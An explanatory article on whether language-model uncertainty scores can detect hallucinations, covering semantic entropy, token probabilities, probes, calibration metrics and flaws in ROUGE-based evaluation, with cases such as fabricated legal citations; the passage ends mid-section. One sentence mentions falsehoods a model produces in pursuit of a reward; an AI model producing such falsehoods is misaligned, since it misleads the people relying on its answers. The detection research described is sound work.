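# Are language models' uncertainty estimates reliable enough for factuality checks, hallucination detection and active learning?

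## What is an uncertainty score, and what does each use ask of it?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The resulting text can be false and still read as smoothly as true text. An uncertainty score is a number attached to an answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong; confidence is the same scale reversed. Researchers compute these scores from the token probabilities, for instance, or from how much the model's answers differ when it answers the same question ten times. People use the scores to flag false answers, to decide which claims to check, and to choose which examples to label for training a model.

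The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect", according to Search Engine Journal, which also reported Google's objection that many of the newspaper's examples came from incomplete screenshots. To help a patient here, a warning score would have to be high for this summary and low for correct summaries answering other questions about the same disease. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* criticised the company for playing down its warnings that AI-written medical advice may be wrong. But even a prominent disclaimer could not separate the false summary from the correct ones,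 because it is attached to the topic and would appear beside them all.

A lawyer's brief shows the same difficulty with many statements at once. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York trademark case, Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts that a defence lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 and counsel for another defendant looked up its citations. At least thirteen of the cases did not exist, and eight more existed but did not contain the words the brief quoted from them. The court itself counted 14 invented cases among the 60 in the brief, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), and the lawyer admitted under oath that he had relied on AI. A false citation can't be recognised by its form. One in a later brief, which the lawyer attributed to clerical error, had a well-formed volume and page number that led to an appeal in an unrelated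 criminal case. A useful uncertainty score would have been higher for the 14 invented cases than for the 46 real ones.

### What counts as wrong, and what counts as uncertain

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that is not supported by the source it should rest on. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) separate factuality hallucinations, which contradict the facts or invent them, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt, a supplied document or the model's own reasoning. The advice on fat and the invented cases are factuality hallucinations. If a model summarises a contract and gives a payment term of 30 days where the contract names none, the summary is unfaithful to the document even if the parties agreed on 30 days by telephone. The definition a study adopts determines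 which answers it counts as errors, so a score may do well under one definition and poorly under the other.

Researchers also use "uncertainty" loosely, sometimes for a property of the question and sometimes for a property of one answer. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reserves "uncertainty" for the spread of answers a model might give to a question and "confidence" for the model's belief in one particular answer, but notes that much of the literature uses the words interchangeably. A model asked for a prime number below 100 will give varied answers, though each may deserve full confidence. A score computed for the question alone is the same for every answer, so it cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one when the model gives both on different runs.

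The scatter of prime numbers is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not answer without knowing which country the questioner meant, however much text it was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mainly on English that has to process a language for which little text exists. More training text in that language would reduce the uncertainty.

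The textbook way to separate the two compares several versions of a model, all of them compatible with the training data. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely a set of probabilities spreads: a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has none. In the decomposition that Kang and colleagues set out,

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + mutual information between prediction and model parameters.

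The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information, which measures how much the versions' predictions differ, is the epistemic part. Suppose two versions of a model are given a question with two possible answers. If each version gives each answer a probability of 50%, the averaged prediction is 50–50 and the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one version gives the first answer a probability of 100% and the other gives the second answer 100%, the averaged prediction and the total are the same, but the uncertainty is all epistemic. A score that measures only the total therefore cannot distinguish an open question from a model's lack of knowledge. Liu and colleagues point out that running many versions of a very large model takes too much computation, and that language models have sources of variation that fit neither category neatly, such as the random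 choice of tokens during text generation.

### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the trademark brief, 14 invented cases and 46 real ones make 644 pairs, and a score with an AUROC of 0.9 would rank the invented case higher in about 580 of them.

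A score is calibrated if 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score is from this. It groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 100 answers all have 90% confidence and 70 of them are right, the ECE is 0.2. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. Unlike ECE, which measures only calibration, the Brier score also improves when a score separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

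A score can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be badly calibrated, or be perfectly calibrated and not rank the answers at all. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three scores each assign a confidence to every answer. Score A gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. Score B gives 80% to every answer. Score C gives 98% to 50 answers, 49 of which are right, and 62% to the other 50, 31 of which are right.

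| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.198 | 0.181 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.78 | 0 | 0.128 |

Score A ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but it is badly calibrated, since every answer at 95% is wrong. Score B is perfectly calibrated but as useless for finding errors as the general disclaimer. B even has a better Brier score than A, because each of the 20 wrong answers at 95% adds about 0.9 to A's total before averaging. But A's fault is much easier to fix. With enough labelled examples, someone could learn to read A's 99% as 100% and its 95% as zero, which would make every figure in its row perfect. Relabelling can't help B, because all its answers have the same score. More generally, changing a score's values while keeping their order does not change its AUROC.

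Selective prediction means withholding the answers with the highest uncertainty, or handing them to a person. With A, withholding 20 answers removes every error. With B, the choice of which 20 to withhold is arbitrary, so accuracy stays at about 80%. With C, withholding the 50 answers at 62% raises accuracy on the remainder to 98%, but leaves half the questions unanswered. Researchers plot accuracy against the share of answers withheld. Kang and colleagues summarise this curve with a prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 when the score does no better than random withholding and 1 when it removes all the wrong answers first.

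### What the three uses need

A hallucination detector usually flags each answer whose uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. The score need not be a probability, because a threshold can be set on any scale. The detector has to miss few errors while raising few enough false alarms that people keep reading the flags. AUROC is only a rough guide to this, since it averages over all thresholds and a working detector uses one. Two scores with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at that threshold. For example, one score might identify a third of the errors with hardly any false alarms but do little better than chance on the rest. That would suit a busy reviewer, but not a hospital that needs to catch most errors.

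A factuality check needs a separate score for each claim, because one score per answer is too coarse. A single high score for the whole trademark brief would not have shown which of its 60 citations to look up. Even one score per citation would have been hard to interpret for the eight cases that were real but misquoted, because each of those citations claimed both that the case existed and that it contained the quoted words.

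A checker who cannot check everything also needs the score to be a probability. For example, a text about a drug might contain a dose with a 5% chance of being wrong and a founding year for the manufacturer with a 40% chance. If a wrong dose would do 100 units of damage and a wrong year 1 unit, the expected damage is 5 units for the dose and 0.4 for the year. The checker should therefore start with the dose, even though ranking by uncertainty would put the year first. This calculation works only if the 5% and the 40% are calibrated, and it cannot be done with ranks or scores on an arbitrary scale.

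Active learning aims instead to improve a model with as few human labels as possible. A hospital might want a model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine, but its nurses have time to label only 200 out of many thousands. Some messages are so vague that two nurses would disagree about them. The model will be uncertain about these and often wrong, but labeling them improves it little because the uncertainty is aleatoric. Thirty misclassified near-copies of one message count as thirty errors, but labels after the first few add almost nothing. A message that the model sorts correctly by a narrow margin may be well worth labeling if many other messages lie close to the same boundary. The nurses need a score that picks out epistemic uncertainty and a way to avoid duplicates. Calibration hardly matters to them, since rescaling the scores doesn't change which 200 messages score highest.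 A high AUROC for finding errors doesn't guarantee a good selection either.

### One detector, 1,000 answers

If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones will flag 40 wrong answers and 190 correct ones. The 770 unflagged answers include 10 errors, so someone who relies only on those answers reduces the error rate from 5% to 1.3%. But only 17% of the flagged answers are wrong, so someone who reviews them has to check nearly five correct answers for every wrong one. This happens because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 in the full set.

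Error rates differ between settings. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". This is a judgement of quality, not quite a count of false statements. In the trademark brief, 23% of the cases were invented. The table below keeps the detector's 80% and 20% fixed and changes only the number of wrong answers. This is a simplification, because a model that makes fewer errors may make ones that are harder to catch.

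| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Flagged | Wrong among the flagged | Wrong among the unflagged | Checking only the flagged answers is cheapest when one missed error costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 206 | 8 (4%) | 2 of 794 (0.3%) | 26 to 397 checks |
| 50 | 230 | 40 (17%) | 10 of 770 (1.3%) | 6 to 77 checks |
| 200 | 320 | 160 (50%) | 40 of 680 (5.9%) | 2 to 17 checks |

With 200 wrong answers, the flags are far more informative, because half of the flagged answers are wrong. But 5.9% of the unflagged answers are also wrong, which is worse than the 5% error rate in the middle row without a detector.

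The last column takes costs into account. It assumes that every answer costs the same to check and that the person checking always recognises an error. A check is worth making when the answer's probability of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of missing an error, exceeds the cost of the check. In the middle row, a flagged answer is wrong with probability 40/230, so flagged answers are worth checking once a missed error costs more than 5.75 checks. An unflagged answer is wrong with probability 10/770, so once a missed error costs more than 77 checks, the unflagged answers are worth checking too and the detector saves no work. If a missed error costs less than 5.75 checks, as it may for a trivia question, even the flagged answers aren't worth checking.

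Citations in court filings lie far above the upper threshold. Looking up a case takes minutes. After the lawyer repeatedly filed false citations, Judge Failla struck his client's submissions, entered default judgment against the client, and later awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the errors. According to the National Law Review, she also held that submitting cases without reading them would by itself have violated the rules. An uncertainty score could have helped him choose which cases to read first, but he would still have had to read them all.

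When nobody is available to check flagged answers, a flag usually means that the user gets no answer, so a false alarm withholds a correct one. The detector in the middle row would suppress 190 correct answers to stop 40 wrong ones. That may be acceptable for questions about cancer and diet if the patient goes to a dietitian instead, but a shop would probably switch the detector off if its chatbot withheld the opening hours one time in five.

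These calculations require a known error rate, but errors in everyday use often go unrecorded. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* reports that a 60-year-old man was hospitalized with bromide poisoning after ChatGPT told him to replace table salt with sodium bromide, and that his doctors could not see the conversation. Researchers discussing his case in *Nature Health* argue that no one is actively monitoring such exchanges for mistakes. A developer may therefore have to take a threshold from a test set, where the error rate is known, and apply it to questions where nobody has measured that rate.

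## How are the scores computed?

A classifier that sorts messages into urgent and routine has only two outputs, and the probability of the less likely one can serve as its uncertainty score. Generated text is harder to score. Kang and colleagues point out that a language model produces a new probability distribution at every token and could write a practically unlimited number of answers. Researchers have built scores from token probabilities, differences between repeated answers, the model's replies to questions about its own answer, and its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing each token. None of these scores compares the answer with the facts, so each depends on an assumption that links what it measures to whether the answer is true.

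*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, the mutant protein the drug acts on, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutant.

### Sequence probability and token entropy

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens already written. For a question x and an answer y of L tokens,

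P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

The simplest uncertainty score is 1 − P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y given prompt x. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues call this score maximum sequence probability in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. They criticize many studies for leaving it out of their comparisons, even though more elaborate scores often fail to beat it on short answers. The same calculation works for part of an answer, such as one citation in a brief, if the software multiplies only the probabilities of the tokens in that part.

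A longer answer has a lower probability simply because it has more factors. At 95% per token, a 5-token answer has a probability of 77% and a 20-token answer 36%, even if the longer one only adds a phrase like "The molecular target of this drug is". Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) log P(y | x)).

The perplexity is 1.05 for both answers. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If 19 of 20 tokens have a probability of 99% and the letter that separates G12D from G12C has 30%, the perplexity is 1.07, hardly more than 1.05, while the probability of the sequence falls to 25%. Farquhar and colleagues average this way but concede that it has "little theoretical justification". A variant called TokenSAR weights each token by how much the meaning of the answer changes without it, so the decisive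 letter counts for more than "the".

These scores use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. Token entropy uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It computes −Σ p log p at each step and averages the results over the answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the model writes "D" with a probability of 50%. If "C" has the other 50%, the entropy at that step is 0.69 nats, or one bit. If ten other tokens have 5% each, the entropy is 1.84 nats, although the probability of "D" is the same.

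These scores all rely on the assumption that when a model lacks knowledge, its probability spreads over several continuations. But a model learns its probabilities from text, so a mistake repeated in many documents can be a very probable continuation. Probability also spreads over different ways of saying the same thing. For example, a model completing "The programme first appeared on" might give "television" 50%, "TV" 30% and "radio" 20%. If it writes "television", a score based on that token alone records 50%, although the model gives that medium 80% in total.

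Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to remove this second problem. At each step, it substitutes the most likely alternative tokens, and a second model classifies each altered text as entailing the original, contradicting it or doing neither. CCP is the probability of the alternatives that preserve the meaning, divided by the probability of those that preserve or contradict it. For the television programme, this gives 80%. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect without the second model. Its method sorts the vocabulary into 16,000 groups of similar tokens in advance, then adds up the probability of the written token's whole group during generation. It leaves numerals out of the groups because two numbers can have similar internal representations without being equal.

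### Semantic entropy

Entropy can also describe whole answers. The software samples K answers to the same question and averages −log P(y | x) over them. This measure, which Farquhar and colleagues call naive entropy, treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes, so it can be high even when the answers differ only in wording. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups answers that mean the same thing before computing entropy.

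Farquhar and colleagues first sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1, where the software picks tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities, but they excluded the least likely tokens. They sampled one more answer at temperature 0.1, which strongly favours the most likely tokens. They treated this answer as the model's best and marked only this one right or wrong.

The software then groups the answers by mutual entailment, so two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The context is necessary because "Paris" makes no claim on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." The software takes the answers in turn and compares each with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group. Another language model makes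 the comparisons (GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers). Requiring entailment in both directions can split answers that a reader would put together. When one of the models gave both "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, the software counted two meanings, because the year doesn't imply the exact date.

The last step computes the entropy over the groups. The probability of a group, p(c), is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, rescaled so that all the groups add up to 1. Then

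semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

In a simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, p(c) is just the share of the samples that fall into the group. This needs no token probabilities, so it can run on text alone. Suppose that six of ten answers name KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D and one names EGFR, an unrelated protein. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

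If all ten answers name KRAS G12C, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. It is also 0 if all ten name KRAS G12D, because the calculation does not depend on what the drug does. Likewise, the first result would still be 0.90 if six answers named G12D and three named G12C. Each question gets one score, which does not indicate which group is right.

Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy, ln 10 or 2.30 nats. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) divides the entropy by this maximum and subtracts the result from 1 to get a confidence between 0 and 1. The 6–3–1 split has a confidence of 0.61, and ten identical answers have a confidence of 1. The rescaling uses no information about correctness, so it can't calibrate these scores as probabilities of being right, even though they look like probabilities.

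A small sample can also miss a model's less frequent answers. If a model names G12D in 10% of its answers and G12C in the rest, its true semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. But there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten answers in a sample will name G12C, which would make the estimate 0.

### The 2024 test of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues tested the full and discrete versions of the method on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which cover trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, Google searches and elementary arithmetic. Some of these questions come with source passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. GPT-4 labeled each low-temperature answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference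 answer.

| Score | Mean AUROC over 30 pairs of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final internal state | 0.687 |

The results for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well as the full one. The researchers also tested the discrete version on individual claims in biographies written by GPT-4.

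Farquhar and colleagues restricted their method to confabulations, their term for hallucinated answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. Their example is a model that sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D. They explicitly excluded answers that are consistently wrong because the training data were wrong, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. If a model answered G12D all ten times, those answers would be outside the method's scope.

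However, their correctness labels covered both arbitrary and systematic errors without distinguishing them, so they describe their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. That is plausible, since errors the method cannot detect should lower its AUROC, but the size of the effect is unknown without separate labels. They also suggest that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error, because the probe did worse even though it can also detect other kinds. This inference is weaker, since the probe was a simple linear classifier trained on 400 questions per dataset and may have done worse for lack of examples. All six models date from 2023, and the AUROC figures measure how well the scores ranked those models' errors.

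### Graph measures of agreement

Graph measures treat the sampled answers as points in a network and give the link between each pair a strength from 0 to 1, whereas mutual entailment makes a yes-or-no decision about each pair it compares. Vashurin and colleagues describe two ways to set this strength. One divides the number of words two answers share by the number of different words in both together, which gives "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" a similarity of one third, although they contradict each other. The other uses the probability that one answer entails the other, as estimated by a model that compares meanings.

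The degree score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, counting each answer's pairing with itself. With K answers and similarities s_ij between them,

degree score = 1 − (Σ s_ij) / K².

Suppose that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. For the 6–3–1 split, the similarities add up to 36 + 9 + 1 = 46, and the score is 0.54. The method also gives each answer its own average similarity to the whole set, which is 0.6 for each answer of G12C and 0.1 for the answer of EGFR. Unlike semantic entropy, it can therefore rank different answers to one question, though only by how many other answers agree with them.

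A second measure estimates the number of meanings but allows fractions. It puts the similarities in a matrix S and the row totals in a diagonal matrix D, forms the graph Laplacian L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2), and adds up max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of L. If answers are equivalent within each group and have nothing in common across groups, the result is the number of groups, which is 3 in the sotorasib example. For two answers with similarity s, the result is 2/(1 + s), which is 2 if they have nothing in common, 1 if they are equivalent and 1.33 if their similarity is one half. So "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as more than one meaning but fewer than two. A related measure, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of L to give each answer coordinates and measures how far the answers lie from their centre.

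Even with clean groups, the measures don't always rank questions in the same order. The last column of this table shows the simplest alternative, 1 minus the share of the most common answer.

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) | Number of meanings | Degree score | 1 − share of the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
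| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| ten different | 2.30 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The 6–3–1 split is more uncertain than the even split by the first three measures and less uncertain by the last. If the user receives the most common answer, there is a good argument for the last measure, because 60% of the samples give that answer in the 6–3–1 split and only 50% do in the even split. But every measure is at its minimum when all ten answers agree. They all depend on the assumption that a model answers consistently when it knows the answer and inconsistently when it is making one up.

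### Asking the model

P(True) is computed by asking the model whether its own answer is true. In the version Farquhar and colleagues used, the model first samples a set of answers. It then receives these samples along with its main answer and classifies the main answer as (a) true or (b) false. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token "a", and the uncertainty is 1 minus that. Their prompt also included up to 20 earlier questions with the correct verdicts, so this version needs some labelled data. Simpler versions show the model only the question and one answer.

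When token probabilities are unavailable, the software can ask the model the same question repeatedly and count the replies. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 ten times at temperature 1 and used the share of "yes" replies as the confidence, so seven "yes" replies would give 0.7. Ten replies can only produce scores in steps of 0.1, so many answers will tie.

P(True) assumes that a model can recognise a false answer it has just produced. This is reasonable if the answer came from an unlucky choice of token, as it might when the model gives both G12C and G12D a substantial probability. But the same parameters produce the answer and the verdict, so a model that has wrongly learned that sotorasib targets G12D has no independent source from which to correct itself. Developers sometimes use a different model as the judge, which removes this dependence, but the score then measures the second model's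 assessment of the answer and not the first model's uncertainty.

Stated confidence is the probability or verbal hedge that the model itself writes. The model may give it with the answer or in a second turn. Some prompts ask for several guesses with a probability for each, or for reasoning before the number. Vashurin and colleagues include a verbal variant in which the model picks an expression of confidence from a fixed list and the software converts it to a number. These methods need only the model's text output and add few tokens unless the model is asked to reason first.

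Unlike P(True), which is the probability of a token, this score is a number the model writes as part of its text. A model could write "95%" but give the token "true" a probability of only 70% when asked for a verdict on the same answer. The written number is calibrated only if training has made it so, and Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that found models overconfident when they put their uncertainty into words.

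### Density scores and probes

As a model processes text, it represents it at each layer as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Density scores assume that the model makes more mistakes on inputs unlike its training data, and they measure how unusual these lists are. The standard version collects the internal representations h of a set of training examples, computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, and scores a new input by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

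U(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ).

The covariance matrix adjusts the distance for how widely the training examples spread in each direction. If the examples have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a new point 5 units from the mean scores 0.25 along the first axis and 25 along the second. Some inputs would be unusual in any collection of text, so a relative version subtracts the input's distance to a large general collection.

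A density score needs no extra generation, but someone has to choose the training examples. A closed model's real training data are secret, and an open model's are usually too large to process in full. Vashurin and colleagues set aside 1,000 examples from the training part of each test dataset. The score then measures how far a question lies from those 1,000 examples, which is related to what the model has learned but isn't the same thing. Being close to the examples also doesn't guarantee a true answer, because a question about a popular misconception may lie near the middle of them.

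A probe reads the same internal representations but learns from examples which patterns go with errors. The one in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison applies logistic regression to the model's final internal state h:

probability that the answer is wrong = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training fits the weights w and the constant b to a set of answers already labelled as correct or incorrect. Scoring a new answer then takes a single dot product of w and h. Probes are the only scores here that depend on correctness labels by design, so they could in principle detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, if h differs between such answers and correct ones. That difference must also hold for new questions, and it often doesn't when the subject changes.

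### Access and cost

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, sort 46 scores by how much access to the model they require. White-box scores need the model's token probabilities or internal states, while black-box scores work on generated text.

| Score | What it needs from the model | Extra generation | Data needed in advance |
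|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, token entropy | Token probabilities | None | None |
| Semantic entropy | Text; token probabilities for the full version | Several more answers, plus comparisons | None |
| Graph measures | Text | Several more answers, plus comparisons | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or text if repeated | A short verdict, or several | None, or a few labelled examples |
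| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens, or a second turn | None |
| Density scores | Internal states | None | Training examples |
| Probes | Internal states | None | Answers labelled right or wrong |

Cao and colleagues measured how much running time each method adds, using six open models and 3,610 questions derived from Google searches. Perplexity added less than 0.1% to the time needed to answer, P(True) added 7% to 14%, and semantic entropy, with five extra answers per question, added about 250% to 320%. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, semantic entropy added 1,775 seconds and P(True) added 61. Cao and colleagues' own method, which groups tokens, took 12 seconds after a one-off preparation of 34 minutes. Semantic entropy would take longer with the ten samples that Farquhar and colleagues used. Comparing the answers also takes time. Ten identical answers need 18 entailment checks,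 two for each answer after the first, but ten different ones can need up to 90.

The scores that take the least compute need token probabilities, which Bouchard and Chauhan note many commercial interfaces don't provide. OpenAI's interface returns them for some models. In the developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* ("logprobs" are the logarithms of token probabilities), a user posted a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each step from GPT-4.1 nano. Twenty tokens are usually enough to compute sequence probability, but token entropy computed from them is only approximate, since a model may choose among more than 100,000 tokens.

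Access to token probabilities is worse for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, this has been so since o1-preview, released in 2024. GPT-5.1 did return token probabilities with reasoning switched off for the user who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, but it returned an empty list when the user also required the answer in a fixed data format. The documentation page for OpenAI's current flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reasoning levels from "low" to "max" and no setting that switches reasoning off, so Astra returns no token probabilities if the rule for the GPT-5 series still applies. Most of this evidence comes from users' posts, and OpenAI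 can change its interface at any time.

It is less clear whether Google provides token probabilities. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked about an error and was told that Gemini did not yet support token probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. That reply does not apply to Gemini's own interface.

A developer without access to token probabilities or internal states can still use discrete semantic entropy, graph measures, repeated P(True) questions and stated confidence. Sampling takes a lot of compute with a reasoning model, because the model generates new intermediate steps for every extra answer. Token probabilities from a reasoning model, even if available, would need careful interpretation. Once the model has written "so the target must be G12D" in its intermediate steps, the tokens of the final answer are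 nearly certain given that text, and their probabilities don't show whether another run would have taken the same steps.

When a model's interface hides token probabilities, some researchers feed the finished answer to an open model and use that model's token probabilities instead. Vashurin and colleagues object that the second model might never have written that text, so its probabilities give a biased estimate of the first model's uncertainty. The procedure is sound if the same model wrote the answer. Agnimo and colleagues had answers that human annotators had checked for hallucinations, but no token probabilities for them, so they recovered the probabilities by running each answer back through the open model that had written it.

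## How are the scores tested, and when do the tests mislead?

To test an uncertainty score, researchers usually take a few hundred or a few thousand questions with reference answers. The model answers each question, and software computes the score. A person or a program then labels the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. The AUROC depends on these labels, so a wrong label counts against an accurate score.

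Few researchers label the answers by hand. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) examined 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that only six used human labels. The other 61 automated the labelling, and only 14 of those compared the automatic labels with human ones. Twenty-six papers used a language model to judge the answers, and 19 used rules that count overlapping words.

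### Labels from word overlap

The most common overlap rule is ROUGE-L, which researchers originally developed for assessing summaries. It finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. It then takes the harmonic mean of two fractions, the share of the answer's words in this series and the share of the reference's words in it. An answer counts as right if the result reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives three examples of how this fails:

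| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | Wrong, though the answer is right |
| Relief | Elevation | 0 | Wrong, though both describe what a topographic map shows |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Right, though the number is wrong |

The first kind of failure was the most common. If the reference is one word, an answer of L words that contains it has a ROUGE-L score of 2/(L + 1). The score falls below the 0.3 threshold once the answer has six words, so the rule marks almost any full sentence wrong, even if it contains the reference.

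*The Illusion of Progress* tested two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on the question sets NQ-Open (Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. It labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Three people also read 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels and 74% of the judge's. Each method caught 96% of the answers that the readers considered wrong. The 200 answers were chosen to over-represent cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both methods probably do better on ordinary answers. But when the two disagreed, the judge's label usually matched the readers'.

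Without sample answers in the prompt, Mistral got 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions right according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. The change of labels also altered the order of these four scores:

| Score (Mistral, NQ-Open) | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
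| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

EigenScore measures how much the model's internal representations vary across several sampled answers. With ROUGE labels, counting the words in an answer works better than all three uncertainty scores. Semantic entropy ranks last with ROUGE labels but first with judge labels. Switching from ROUGE to judge labels removes about three quarters of perplexity's advantage over chance. The paper reports this drop as 45.9%, the difference between the two AUROCs divided by the lower one.

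ROUGE labels do not always inflate a score's AUROC. On the same questions, the AUROC of Llama's perplexity was 0.709 with ROUGE labels and 0.700 with the judge, and that of its semantic entropy on TriviaQA rose from 0.769 to 0.832 with the judge. The effect of the labels also depends on the format of the answers. Without examples in the prompt, the average AUROC of answer length for Llama was 0.790 with ROUGE labels and 0.643 with the judge. When the prompt included five questions with very short answers, the averages were 0.692 and 0.671. The examples presumably taught the model to answer in the style of the references, so its answers had less extra wording for ROUGE to penalize.

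In another experiment, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. One repetition raised AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.935, and four raised it to 0.964. So a detector can appear to improve even when the facts in the answers haven't changed.

### Random and systematic label errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when label errors merely blur a comparison and when they distort it. Suppose that a share a of the answers labelled right really are right, and a share b of those labelled wrong really are wrong. Suppose also that, among truly right answers and among truly wrong ones, the label errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Their formula then simplifies to

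measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

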